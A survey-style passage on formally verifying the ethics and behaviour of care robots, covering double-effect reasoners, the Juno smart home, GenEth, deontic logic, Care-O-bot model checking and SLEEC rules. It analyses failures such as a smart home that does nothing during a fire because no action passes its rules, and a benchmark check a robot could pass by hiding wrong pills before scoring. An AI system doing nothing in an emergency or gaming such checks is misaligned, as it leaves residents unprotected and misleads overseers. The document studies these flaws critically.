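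The lie meets every condition except the fourth, because the robot uses a false belief to produce good health. Somebody who thinks lying is wrong in itself could give the lie a utility of −1, which would make it fail the first condition too. HERA records which conditions an action violates, and a prototype robot, IMMANUEL, uses this record to explain its verdicts aloud.

In another of their examples, the verdict depends on how causation is defined. An overloaded boat is sinking, and the crew can save three people by throwing the biggest person into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this, and its fourth condition does not rule it out, because the biggest person would have drowned anyway when the boat sank. By the but-for test, throwing him overboard therefore did not cause his death. By the same test, a care robot that revealed a resident's secret an hour before a relative would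 have done so would not cause a breach of privacy. Lindner and colleagues note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist, and *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) formalises the principle in a different logic, so a proof about "double effect" applies only to the version it uses.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

HERA evaluates one situation at a time. In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) rebuilt it inside a BDI agent called Juno. Juno updates its model as circumstances change, and AJPF can check the agent. While working on Juno, the team found a fault that they did not describe in that paper, but Dennis and Fisher published it in 2024.

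The agent runs a house at night, and the house is on fire. It can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A simplified version of the model has four mechanisms:

- The lights are on if the house turns them on.
- People can see if the lights are on or it is daylight.
- People leave if the house attempts an evacuation and they can see.
- People are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house.

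Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The model lists two intentions: the house turns on the lights so that they will be on, and attempts an evacuation so that people will leave. Its designers expected the house to do both. Here is how that option fares if every utility the model omits counts as zero:

| Condition | Result | Reason |
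|---|---|---|
| 1. Action good or neutral | Met | Neither action has a utility of its own |
| 2. No bad consequence intended | Not met | The house intends the lights to be on, which scores −1 |
| 3. Some good consequence intended | Not met | The model does not list safety as an intention, and people leaving scores 0 |
| 4. No bad means to a good end | Not met | Without the lights nobody can see, leave or be safe |
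| 5. Good outweighs bad | Met | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the failure to the fourth condition, which they had not fully understood when they built the model. The other two failures look like side effects of simplifying the model for print. In the 2023 talk, Dennis gives a fuller list, in which being able to see is worth 0 or 2 depending on the context, and a fire makes the house dangerous. Without the fire, nothing in the model would make the house dangerous.

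The fuller list also assigns a utility of −1 to people leaving the house, which creates the same problem. Leaving is a means to safety, so an evacuation would violate the fourth condition even in daylight. The 2021 version of Juno avoids this by setting the utility of leaving to zero whenever there is a fire.

None of the other options is permissible either. If the house tries to evacuate people in the dark, nobody can see to leave, so the attempt does no good. If it only turns on the lights, it uses electricity and the people are still inside. When Juno finds no permissible action, it does nothing.

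The fourth condition depends only on whether a consequence is bad, not on how bad it is. Reducing the cost of the lights from 1 to a thousandth, or raising the value of safety from 10 to a million, would not change the result. Most people would say that a penny's worth of electricity should not count against saving lives.

### Moving the cost

The designers of Juno could not agree on how to resolve the example. By 2024, Dennis and Fisher were moving towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence, caused by the lights. One example in the 2021 paper already does this.

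Suppose, then, that having the lights on scores 0 and leads to electricity consumption, which scores −1. To apply the but-for test, the program sets the consumption to false and leaves the lights on. People can still see and get out, so the consumption is not a cause of their safety, and the fourth condition is met. The second condition is also met, because the house now intends only that the lights be on, which is neutral. The third still requires the house to intend people's safety. Juno can supply that intention because it infers an action's purpose from a list of the system's overall goals, which includes safety. The total is still 9, so the house may turn on the lights and evacuate people.

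This repair seems right, but it reverses the verdict by changing only the description of the case, not the facts about the house, the fire or the electricity bill. The same change would excuse the lie to Mr Smith. If we give his false belief a utility of 0 and add a later consequence, "betrayed trust", with a utility of −1, the lie meets all five conditions. Somebody has to judge whether the harm lies in the means or comes after it, because the logic cannot settle this.

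### Why approval is not enough

One argument for explicit, top-down machine ethics is that the people affected can read and approve the values, so the system would be correct by construction and need no further verification. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home example to refute this. Each line of the model looks reasonable. A resident who read that light costs 1 and safety is worth 10 would probably approve, and the experts who wrote the model missed the problem themselves.

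They conclude that ethical reasoners need both kinds of check that ETHAN went through, one to show that the reasoner implements its theory correctly and one to show that the theory and the chosen values give the right answer in particular scenarios. The smart home's reasoner would pass the first, since double effect does forbid the evacuation as described. But the smart home fails the obvious scenario check, which is whether it always evacuates in a fire, day or night.

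In the 2023 talk, Dennis also distinguishes probing specific cases from "sanity checking", which covers overriding safety concerns and legal constraints. Sanity checks are particularly useful in care because people can agree on them without agreeing on a moral theory. For example, utilitarians and Catholic theologians would both want residents evacuated from a burning house.

Dennis and colleagues had used AJPF to prove a property of this kind in 2021:

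always (B fire → eventually D evacuate).

Here D means that the agent attempts an action. The formula means that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it will at some point attempt to evacuate the house. AJPF explored every combination and sequence of contexts, and the property held for both a utilitarian and a Kantian version of the agent. The formula sets no deadline and covers only the attempt, so it would hold even if the evacuation failed.

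The Kantian version uses a rule that Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, had added to HERA. Kant held that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. HERA's formula is

for every person p: means(p) → end(p).

A person is a means if something the action brings about on the way to its goal affects them, and an end if the goal itself benefits them. The Kantian rule can only veto actions. On an evening with no emergency, for example, it provides no basis for the house to turn on the lights rather than evacuate everybody. Dennis and colleagues therefore let the utilitarian reasoner choose among the actions the Kantian rule permitted, and this reasoner is presumably responsible for much of the Kantian agent's prompt response to fire.

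Where theories do disagree, the models help to show why. *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems* (Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues, 2018) describes a smart home shortly before Christmas. A video game would keep a child quiet but is bad for the child. Without a reminder, the mother would use the quiet time to watch television instead of wrapping presents. The utilitarian house turns on the game and gives no reminder, because she gets more out of television than out of wrapping. The Kantian house turns on the game and reminds her about the presents, so that the goal of the action benefits the child. Under the doctrine of double effect, the house does nothing, because both other options use a harm to the child as a means. No option satisfies all three theories, even in this low-stakes decision.

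All of these verdicts depend on a hand-written model. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, points out that a HERA agent cannot revise its causal model in light of new information. If the fire has cut the power, the house will still calculate that turning on the lights lets people see. Juno can switch between values and background facts that its users have prepared for different contexts, but it cannot discover a new mechanism. Juno also requires that contexts which can occur together never assign different values to the same thing. This requirement avoids conflicts between contexts but provides no way to resolve them.

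Lindner and colleagues did relax one assumption, that the robot knows what people value. Their robot holds several models at once, each with a probability, and updates them when it sees people praise or condemn something. In a deliberately silly example, it begins with no idea whether baking a cake is good, or whether killing three people is. After it has seen one cake praised and one death condemned, its confidence that a utilitarian may bake the cake rises from 50% to 80%. That is too low for such an obvious question, but the method gives the robot a measure of its own doubt and a reason to ask.

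### Learning a principle from ethicists

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, work from particular cases towards a principle. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that builds a rule from ethicists' judgements. The program learns in the way Charisi and colleagues describe, from pairs of actions with the better one marked.

GenEth starts with a rule so general that it counts every action as preferable to every other. For each judgement the ethicist enters, the program also generates the reverse, in which the worse action is ranked as preferable. It then tightens the rule until the rule covers all the judgements and none of the reversals, adding an alternative clause whenever tightening would exclude a genuine judgement. If two cases look identical but the ethicist judges them differently, the program detects the contradiction.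 The ethicist must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases or a finer scale for an existing feature.

Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a principle learned in this way for an eldercare robot. A resident refuses medication, and the robot must either notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or leave the matter alone. The program scores each option for preventing harm (−1 to +1), for benefit (−2 to +2) and for respecting autonomy (−1 to +1), then subtracts the scores for staying silent from those for notifying. The robot should notify if

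Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1),

where Δ is the difference and a positive Δharm means that notifying prevents more harm. In words, the robot notifies if this prevents harm, or if it brings a large benefit, or if it costs the resident little autonomy and isn't much worse in other ways. Three cases show the rule at work:

| If the resident misses the tablet | Δharm | Δbenefit | Δautonomy | Robot's choice |
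|---|---|---|---|---|
| They come to harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| They lose a modest benefit | 0 | +2 | −2 | Stay silent |
| They lose a large benefit | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |

The rule is short enough for a nurse or a resident to read, and its consequences are easy to trace. One is that autonomy never outweighs harm, because the first clause does not mention autonomy. If a competent resident understands the risk and refuses anyway, the robot still tells the nurse. The rule also treats an uncomfortable night and a stroke alike, because it has only one degree of harm on each side of zero. GenEth would have to widen the scale if an ethicist entered a case in which that difference mattered, so the rule depends heavily on which cases the ethicists think of. In GenEth's worked example, about when a car should take over from its driver, the first case produced a rule based only on the driver's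 autonomy, and by the fourth case the rule had three clauses.

A robot that has to rank many possible actions needs transitive comparisons, meaning that if A is preferable to B and B to C, then A must be preferable to C. Anderson and Anderson describe their principles as transitive, but the medication rule is not when applied to more than the two actions it was meant for. For example, three actions might have the same harm and benefit scores but autonomy scores of −1, 0 and +1. The third clause allows a loss of one point, so the rule ranks the first action above the second and the second above the third. It does not rank the first above the third, because that would lose two points. Bremner and colleagues had to exclude a similar irregularity, circular preferences, from their proofs about the NAO. The medication rule's scores allow only 45 different actions, so a program could check all 91,125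 ordered triples for transitivity almost instantly.

The sorting matters because the Andersons want principles to drive everything a robot does, not only to veto bad actions. Their imagined robot, ETHEL, works in an assisted living facility and repeatedly ranks charging its battery, visiting residents, fetching things and giving reminders. When a resident deep in conversation puts off his medication, ETHEL accepts the delay. Later, he ignores a second reminder after a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in pain without the medication, and ETHEL fetches a nurse. The Andersons tried out a prototype on a Nao robot, and Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) applied the approach to a simulated and a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*.

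The Andersons tested GenEth's principles with the ethical Turing test, which compares the machine's answers with an ethicist's, and report that the principles passed. This is useful evidence that a rule generalises beyond the cases it came from, although ethicists both supply the judgements and mark the test.

### Obligation and permission

Temporal logic describes what a system does. Deontic logic adds what it ought to do, with an operator O for "it is obligatory that". An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if it is not forbidden. For the fallen resident, a designer might write

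always ((fallen and not refused) → O(eventually call)).

In words, at every moment, if the resident has fallen and has not refused help, the robot is obliged to call at some point. Without the O, the formula would be false of any robot that failed to call. The O allows the formula to be true even in that case, so designers can also specify what the robot is then obliged to do, such as alerting a neighbour.

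Deontic logic also has awkward consequences. In the standard system, if the robot ought to deliver a tablet, then it ought to deliver the tablet or throw it away. The inference is formally harmless, but a robot programmed to take the second obligation at face value could satisfy it by throwing the tablet away.

Researchers have begun to apply these logics to real systems, though none of the examples below is a care robot. In *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised part of an industry proposal for how self-driving cars should behave and found that some of its logical consequences were undesirable. *Formal Raising* describes two more recent examples. Priya and Rao (2025) combined obligation with temporal logic and used automated theorem proving to check fairness and explainability in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the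 risk of reoffending. Ghosh and Smith labelled each action in their model of an unmanned aircraft as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and applied model checking.

Dyoub and Lisi, who wrote about ethical risk in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, distrust attempts to build ethics from philosophical theories. They consider the theories incompatible, and think the theories are meant to explain what is right rather than to serve as decision procedures. They instead use rules that experts write for one domain, such as "if the risk is high, notify the nurse". They convert the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between conditions as rules take effect, and search it for missing rules, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundancy.

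Contradictions can be hard to see when they involve several rules. Suppose that refusing an important tablet makes the risk high, and that the robot should notify when the risk is high and a nurse is on duty. Under a third rule, perhaps added to protect privacy, the robot should not notify if someone refuses an important tablet while a nurse is on duty. Each rule sounds sensible, but together they require the robot both to notify and not to notify. A structural check finds this contradiction without anyone having to decide which rule is right. However, it tests only for consistency, so a consistent set of cruel rules would also pass.

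### Whose ethics?

The obvious objection to this work is that there is no agreed ethics to verify against. Chen, Arkin and colleagues note in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction* that people do not agree on a correct moral theory for humans, let alone for robots. Dennis and Fisher concede that many well-known dilemmas have no accepted answer. One example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. People's judgements about it differ across populations and change with small changes to the story. If nobody can state the correct output, it is hard to see what a proof of correctness would establish.

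*Formal Raising* answers that a proof is always relative to a declared ethical model. In its illustrative ranking, protecting life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90 and respecting autonomy 70. Under that ranking, as under Asimov's laws, the robot calls an ambulance for the competent person on the floor against their wishes if it predicts serious harm. If a care home swapped the last two priorities, the same program would respect the person's refusal, at least where life was not in danger. Formalisation makes the difference between the two rankings visible and lets each home see what its choice entails, but it cannot settle which ranking is right.

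This answer is sound but leaves two problems. Families choosing a robot may hear that its ethics have been "mathematically verified" but not which theory the proof assumed. The declared model also has to describe the situation correctly. *Formal Raising* gives the example of an assistant that puts misleading emotional pressure on its user. If the software that interprets the conversation fails to classify this as manipulation, the reasoner will approve it.

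The objection is weakest for the worst failures found so far. People could see that the smart home was wrong without resolving a dispute in moral philosophy, because its designers had specified something other than what they intended and had not noticed. Checks against widely shared judgements can catch such errors even when people disagree about trolley problems, and those judgements probably cover a good deal of care work.

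Researchers differ on what a machine should do when there is no agreed ethical answer. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. They expect such cases to be fewer than people fear, since we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. GenEth can also locate a disagreement by showing whether the parties differ over which features a case has, the degree to which they are present, or how much weight they deserve. Lindner and colleagues propose that the robot consult several moral theories and, when they conflict, hesitate and ask a human. *Formal Raising* likewise reports a tie and leaves it to a person or a further rule, because an arbitrary tie-break would give a false impression of certainty.

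Asking is the best of these policies when somebody is there to answer. In a private home at night there may be nobody, and a robot that does nothing leaves the person on the floor. Designers therefore have to choose what the robot does when the theory gives no answer, and that default deserves as much scrutiny as the theory. Juno's default is to do nothing, which is reasonable for a video game but would be disastrous for a robot in a fire.

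Dennis and colleagues also ask who gets consulted when a team writes down the values, who is left out, and when society's values should override an individual's. Dennis has since questioned whether philosophical frameworks are the right starting point for practical machines, since ordinary people manage to behave morally without using them much. Dennis hoped to explore reasoning about responsibilities instead, which is closer to how a care home already divides its work.

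## Proofs about a care robot's daily behaviour: the Care-O-bot studies

Most of a care robot's daily tasks, such as announcing the doorbell, carrying things on a tray and reminding someone to take their medicine, require no moral theory. But the robot can do only one at a time, and the person may suffer if it neglects the wrong task. Researchers at the universities of Liverpool and Hertfordshire used model checking to study how one robot, Care-O-bot, handles these competing duties. They built two models of the same rules and found that the second did not meet requirements that the first had met.

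### The house and the rules

The University of Hertfordshire's Robot House is an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield where researchers run experiments with people and robots. In *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Personal Robotic Assistant*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2014) count more than 50 sensors in the house. These detect an open fridge door or drawer, somebody sitting on a chair and the flush of the toilet. Care-O-bot, which the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA designed as a "robot butler", has an arm, a movable tray, coloured lights, a synthetic voice and a screen on which the user can choose what it does next.

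The robot's decisions come from a database of rules, grouped into 31 default behaviours. Each behaviour has preconditions and a list of actions. Dixon, Webster and colleagues, in *The fridge door is open* (2014), give an example. If the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted the user, it does the following:

1. Turn its light yellow, drive to the living room and turn the light white.
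2. Say "The fridge door is open!"
3. Cancel any outstanding errand to the charger, the table or the sofa.
4. Offer the user a choice between sending it to the kitchen and having it wait.
5. Record that it has alerted the user.

As a side effect of the third step, a fridge alert cancels the errand if the user has just sent the robot to the sofa, and she has to ask again. The alert does not cancel an errand to the kitchen.

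Each behaviour also has a priority from 0 to 90. When several are eligible, the robot runs the one with the highest priority. Some behaviours stop if one with a higher priority becomes eligible while they are running, and others always finish.

| Behaviour | Priority | Can others interrupt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Announce the doorbell | 70 | No |
| Fridge alert | 60 | No |
| Five o'clock medicine reminder | 50 | Yes |
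| Go to the kitchen, sofa or table | 40 | Yes |
| Suggest watching television | 30 | Yes |
| Sleep | 10 | Yes |

The robot therefore gives an open fridge priority over the user's medicine. In Moor's terms it is an implicit ethical agent, and these priority numbers are part of its ethics.

### A model with a person in it

Webster and colleagues worked within the Trustworthy Robotic Assistants project, which combined proof with simulation and user tests. They wrote their model in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines share work, which NASA had used for teams of astronauts and robots. The work had four steps:

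1. They rewrote the robot's rules in a plain "if this, then do that" form.
2. They turned each rule into a Brahms "workframe", which lists some conditions and the activities that follow. Rules that ask the user a question needed several workframes.
3. They added a house, a clock and a person. The model covers an afternoon from noon to 6 p.m., with medicine due at five. At any point the person may go to the kitchen or the living room, sit down to watch television, send the robot to either room, or do nothing.
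4. A program translated all this into the input language of SPIN, a long-established model checker, which explored every possible afternoon.

They checked four requirements. In the formulas, B(robot, x) means that the robot believes x.

| Requirement | Formula | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the person sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually goes there | always (B(robot, B(person, sent to kitchen)) → eventually B(robot, in kitchen)) | Holds | 20.7 s |
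| If the person sends the robot to the sofa, it eventually goes there | always (B(robot, B(person, sent to sofa)) → eventually B(robot, at sofa)) | Holds | 20.7 s |
| If somebody is on the sofa with the television on, the robot eventually goes there and offers to watch too | always ((B(house, sofa occupied) and B(house, television above 10 watts)) → eventually (B(robot, at sofa) and B(robot, has asked))) | Holds | 30.7 s |
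| At 5 p.m., the robot eventually believes that the medicine is due | always (B(clock, 5 p.m.) → eventually B(robot, medicine due)) | Holds | 20.3 s |

The television check covered 746,497 states, and the others covered 652,573 each. Every check used at least 10 gigabytes of memory on a laptop with 16, and the researchers thought adding more rules would probably use up the rest.

The medicine formula is weaker than the requirement it was meant to express, which was that the robot should remind the person at the right time. A robot that believed all evening that the medicine was due but never mentioned it would satisfy the formula.

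Webster and colleagues also assumed in their model that nobody rings the doorbell and that the person does one thing at a time, so only one behaviour can be eligible at any moment. They left out interruptions and the choice between competing behaviours. They called their model of the person basic and wanted later versions to include the doorbell and visitors.

### A model in which anything can happen

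Dixon and colleagues skipped Brahms and translated the rules by hand into the input language of another model checker, NuSMV. One variable holds the behaviour the robot has selected, another the behaviour it is carrying out, and a third the step it has reached. They listed the behaviours in order of priority, and NuSMV selects the first one whose preconditions hold.

This model contains no person. Instead, the doorbell, television, sofa and fridge sensors can each switch on or off at any moment, so several behaviours may compete. It has 130,593 reachable states, a fifth as many as the Brahms model, mainly because it avoids the overhead of translating Brahms and omits short delays. The researchers checked seven properties:

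| Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| If the fridge is open and the user does not know, the robot eventually goes to the living room and then says so | Fails | 11.1 s |
| The same, once the robot has selected the fridge alert | Holds | 12.3 s |
| If the user sends the robot to the kitchen, it eventually gets there | Fails | 7.7 s |
| The same, if the robot at some point selects the trip | Fails | 9.3 s |
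| If somebody is on the sofa with the television on, and the robot has not joined in for an hour, it eventually goes over and offers to | Fails | 11.6 s |
| If the robot starts to raise its tray, the tray eventually rises and the robot then records this | Holds | 6.4 s |
| If a fridge alert becomes due during a trip to the kitchen, the robot breaks off the trip at the next step, unless it is moving its tray | Holds | 6.9 s |

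The researchers expected all seven results. The first two properties differ by a single condition. In logic, the one that holds is

always ((fridge open and not alerted and alert selected) → eventually (in living room and eventually says "fridge door open")).

Nothing can interrupt the fridge alert once it starts, but the property fails without the words "and alert selected", because the robot might announce the doorbell instead. A trip to the kitchen, by contrast, can be interrupted halfway by something more important.

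The kitchen and television requirements had both held in the Brahms model. The assumptions about what else might happen in the house had since changed, but the robot's rules had not. The proof that the robot goes where it is sent had depended on the assumption that the doorbell would not ring.

A failed check can result from an unrealistic model rather than a fault in the robot's rules. In a 2015 lecture, *Towards Verification of Domestic Robot Assistants*, Dixon points out that the doorbell in this model could ring at every moment forever, which no real visitor would do. A designer could add the assumption that the house always falls quiet again for long enough for the robot to finish an errand, and repeat the check. Any failure that remained would be a fault in the rules.

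A model that allows impossible events produces false alarms, but a property that holds in it should also hold in ordinary life, provided the rest of the model is right. Leaving out possible events is worse when somebody depends on the robot, because it produces false assurance.

### The five o'clock reminder

None of the seven properties concerns medicine, although a missed dose could matter far more than a warm fridge. The rules themselves appear in a dissertation by Gainer, in *Verification for a Robotic Assistant*, so it is possible to work through the reminder by hand. The natural requirement is

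always ((after 5 p.m. and medicine due) → eventually says "It's time for your medicine").

When its preconditions hold, the reminder has five stages:

1. Drive to the sofa, changing the light on the way.
2. Say that it is time for the medicine.
3. Offer some choices on the screen.
4. Set "medicine due" to false.
5. Set "follow-up needed" to true.

A minute later, a separate behaviour sends the robot back to the sofa to ask "Have you taken your medicine?"

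Suppose that the user has left the fridge open. The fridge alert has the higher priority, and in Gainer's account of the scheduler it can cut in between any two actions. The effect on the user depends on when it does:

| When the fridge alert cuts in | What the robot does afterwards | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot mentions the medicine | Starts the reminder again, because "medicine due" is still true | The reminder comes late |
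| After it has spoken, but before stage 4 | Gives the whole reminder again | Somebody with a poor memory might take a second dose |
| Between stages 4 and 5 | Nothing, because neither flag is true | The follow-up question never comes |

The requirement fails in a model where interruptions can last for ever. If they end at midnight, it holds, but only because the robot gives the reminder at five the next day. The gap between stages 4 and 5 probably lasts a fraction of a second, so a tester could watch the robot for months without seeing an interruption in it. A model checker that represents the two stages separately would find such an interruption immediately, given the right property to check.

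One fix is to make the reminder uninterruptible, so that the robot finishes all five stages once it starts. This would prevent the repeated reminder and the lost question. The reminder could still start late, so the designer would also have to give it a higher priority than the fridge and the doorbell. A visitor might then have to wait on the step while the robot drives to the sofa. Dixon warns in the lecture, in general terms, that designers must take care over resetting such flags when a behaviour is interruptible.

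A more basic problem with Gainer's list is that the reminder can run only when another behaviour calls it, and none does. Taken literally, these rules never produce a reminder or a follow-up question, though somebody may have switched the reminder off deliberately for an experiment. Gainer still got the same results as Dixon and colleagues when checking counterparts of all seven properties against this list, so checks can succeed even if the robot never mentions the medicine.

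Restoring the reminder would not guarantee that the user hears it. The robot drives to the sofa regardless of where she is, speaks, and records the job as done. The formula above is satisfied even if she is upstairs and the room is empty. A better requirement would be that the robot speaks in the room where the user is, but the NuSMV model does not represent her location. Dixon's lecture sketches an improved model in which the person moves from room to room and can, for example, open the fridge only when in the kitchen.

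### Does the model match the robot?

Hand translation is slow and error-prone, and Hertfordshire kept changing the rules. Gainer therefore wrote CRutoN, a program that converts the rule database into NuSMV input. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues later presented it in a conference paper, *CRutoN* (2017). The program prompted its operator only once while translating the rules. If a new rule uses unfamiliar wording, the operator has to supply a short definition. CRutoN also corrects small inconsistencies in the names of variables and behaviours, which is convenient but could hide a fault if the robot itself failed to recognise a misspelt name.

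Automation prevents copying errors, but researchers can still misunderstand how the robot works. Nobody had written a formal specification of how it runs its rules, so the Liverpool researchers had to work this out from the database and from conversations with the Hertfordshire team. By 2015 they had learned that behaviours of equal priority can interrupt each other, which they had not realised when they built the NuSMV model. Eight behaviours, including all the errands, share priority 40. The three properties that held probably still do, because two concern behaviours that cannot be interrupted and the third concerns an interruption by a higher-priority behaviour. This was luck, as a proof about two competing errands might have been wrong.

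The handwritten model also handles ties differently from the real robot. The robot chooses at random between eligible behaviours of equal priority, whereas the model always picks the same one and so never explores the alternatives. CRutoN has an optional setting that restores the random choice.

The researchers simplified time heavily. The handwritten model drops delays of a minute or less and measures the hour before a television invitation in 15-minute steps. Driving across the house and changing the colour of a light each take one step. CRutoN's default model also ignores conditions such as "open for more than 30 seconds". Including these conditions made the model roughly sixteen times larger. Some temporal logics can express deadlines, such as "within ten minutes", but checking them requires a model that keeps track of the minutes.

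The NuSMV model partly covers sensor errors. Its fridge sensor can change at any moment, so the checks include the robot's response to a false reading. But the model has no separate record of whether the door is really open, so it cannot be used to determine how often the robot would be wrong. The model does have separate variables for the tray's physical position and the robot's record of it, but the physical tray always rises on command, so the proof about the tray does not cover a jammed motor.

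The team found a small bug, a flag that a behaviour set wrongly, by reading the rules rather than by running the model checker. Translating rules into logic forces somebody to read each one closely, which may be nearly as useful as the proofs.

Residents can also add behaviours, such as "If it is 2pm remind me to take my medicine", all of which have priority zero in the Robot House. In the default rules, "sleep" has priority 10 and no preconditions. By Gainer's account of the scheduler, "sleep" is therefore always eligible to run and always takes precedence over the resident's reminder, so the reminder would never sound alongside these rules unless the real scheduler works differently. Dixon proposed checking each new behaviour for conflicts as the user enters it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, lists Care-O-bot among its case studies and notes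 that the researchers later provided verification support for user-defined behaviours.

### What nobody asked the model checker

The properties in both studies came from engineers. Webster and colleagues expected many requirements to come from users and called for research on how to collect and formalise them. Dixon concedes in her lecture that the seven properties mostly concern how the behaviours operate, and that requirements for the robot would have been better.

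In *Towards Robots for Social Engagement* (2017), Cucco, Fisher and colleagues, also at Liverpool, list worries of a different kind. A robot with access to every room may intrude on its user's privacy, and a hacker may get into its computer. A patient who refuses medicine may be angry, and the robot will be unable to respond appropriately. Two people may give it conflicting instructions. Patients may become attached to a robot and be distressed when it is taken away.

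Temporal logic could express some of these worries. "Never enter the bathroom uninvited" is a simple formula, but it would hold trivially in the NuSMV model, because the robot can be in only six places and none of them is a bathroom or a bedroom. The model covers only the robot's errands, so it can't be used to check who has access to the toilet sensor's data, which depends on the whole house.

Pressure on the user can also be partly expressed in formal terms. Five minutes after a fridge alert, another behaviour clears the record of it, so the robot will return every few minutes for as long as the door stays open. Someone defrosting the fridge could find this maddening. Proving a limit, such as three alerts an hour, would require a counter and a clock in the model. Dignity and attachment are harder to express because they depend on how the person feels about the robot's actions, which no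 variable in either model records. Experiments with people can investigate some of these feelings, and the same house later hosted one on whether people trust a faulty robot.

### Later work on home robots

Running the formal model on the robot is one way to narrow the gap between the two. *A formal implementation of Behavior Trees to act in robotics* (2025) presents a tool that converts any behaviour tree, a branching diagram that determines what a robot tries next, into a formal model. Engineers can check the model first, then connect it to the robot's real sensors and actions so that it controls the robot. With this approach, the Liverpool team would not have had to guess how the robot handled ties. The approach does not address wrong sensor readings or unpredictable people, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still lists modelling an unpredictable environment among the field's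 main challenges.

*Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) addresses a task in which the robot touches the person throughout, and checks the robot's behaviour while it is working rather than beforehand.

*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated test for robots that work with a home's networked devices, uses temporal logic to check the robot's behaviour, but each check covers only a single run. Its 20 core tasks and four extension tasks include checks that a pan never burns and that the robot never sends the emergency services a false alarm. These requirements are much closer to what a resident cares about than whether one errand interrupts another.

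The check that the robot has withheld the wrong pills requires only that no wrong box be within the resident's reach at the moment of scoring. A robot could put the wrong pills beside her, remove them before scoring, and still pass. Requiring that a wrong box never be within her reach would make that robot fail.

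## Checking a care robot's social and ethical rules

The properties that the Liverpool researchers checked on Care-O-bot came from engineers. A nurse, a lawyer or a resident would probably have asked for different ones, but few of them could write temporal logic. Researchers at the universities of York and Toronto have therefore worked on a language, close to ordinary English, in which people from many professions can write rules for a robot. They call these SLEEC rules because they express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. They have also built programs that search the rules for mistakes. More than half of the mistakes in their largest set of case studies were gaps, meaning situations in which a robot could obey every rule and still do something its designers wanted to prevent.

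### From a principle to a rule

The principle "respect autonomy" is too vague for a robot to follow. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to make such principles specific. Their example is a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. It has cameras, speech recognition and a touch screen, and it can open the curtains and call a support team by voice or video.

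A group that might include ethicists, lawyers, carers, users and engineers begins by listing the principles that matter for the robot. Townsend and colleagues start from seven basic duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross proposed, such as justice and not harming others, and add principles from law, professional codes and local custom. Unlike ETHAN's designers, they do not rank the principles, because they think the importance of each one depends on the situation.

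For each principle, the group looks for a proxy, something concrete that can stand in for it. Assent is a proxy for autonomy because the robot cannot tell whether someone is living by her own choices, but it can ask permission and listen for a yes. The group then links the proxy to a capability the robot needs, in this case speech recognition. If the robot lacks that capability, the engineers have to add it, and their choice of hardware can raise new concerns. For example, a camera used to detect motion may film the user undressed, while an infrared sensor reveals little about her.

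A rule used as a proxy for an ethical principle covers less than the principle does. If a robot uses consent as its proxy for autonomy, for example, it would treat a confused or frightened person's autonomy as respected whenever she said yes, even though she may say yes to anything. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules about privacy do not capture everything that respect for privacy involves, and they present their method as a proof of concept.

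### How the curtain rule grew

The simplest curtain rule, based on the user's autonomy, is that the robot opens the curtains when she tells it to. But the neighbours may see her if she is undressed, so the rule needs an exception, which the researchers call a defeater. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) quotes the rule with two defeaters. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway.

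| User who asks for open curtains | No defeater | One defeater | Two defeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dressed | Opens | Opens | Opens |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Opens | Refuses and explains | Refuses and explains |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens | Refuses and explains | Opens |

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a language for writing a care robot's social and ethical rules. The basic form is "when this event happens, then respond like this, unless this condition holds". An event, such as a request or a fall, happens at a particular moment. A condition depends on measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any time, such as whether the user is dressed. A response can have a deadline and a fallback in case the robot misses it. When several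 "unless" clauses, called defeaters, apply, the last one takes precedence. The lawyers, ethicists and psychologists who helped to design the language strongly preferred "unless" to a string of ifs and elses, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

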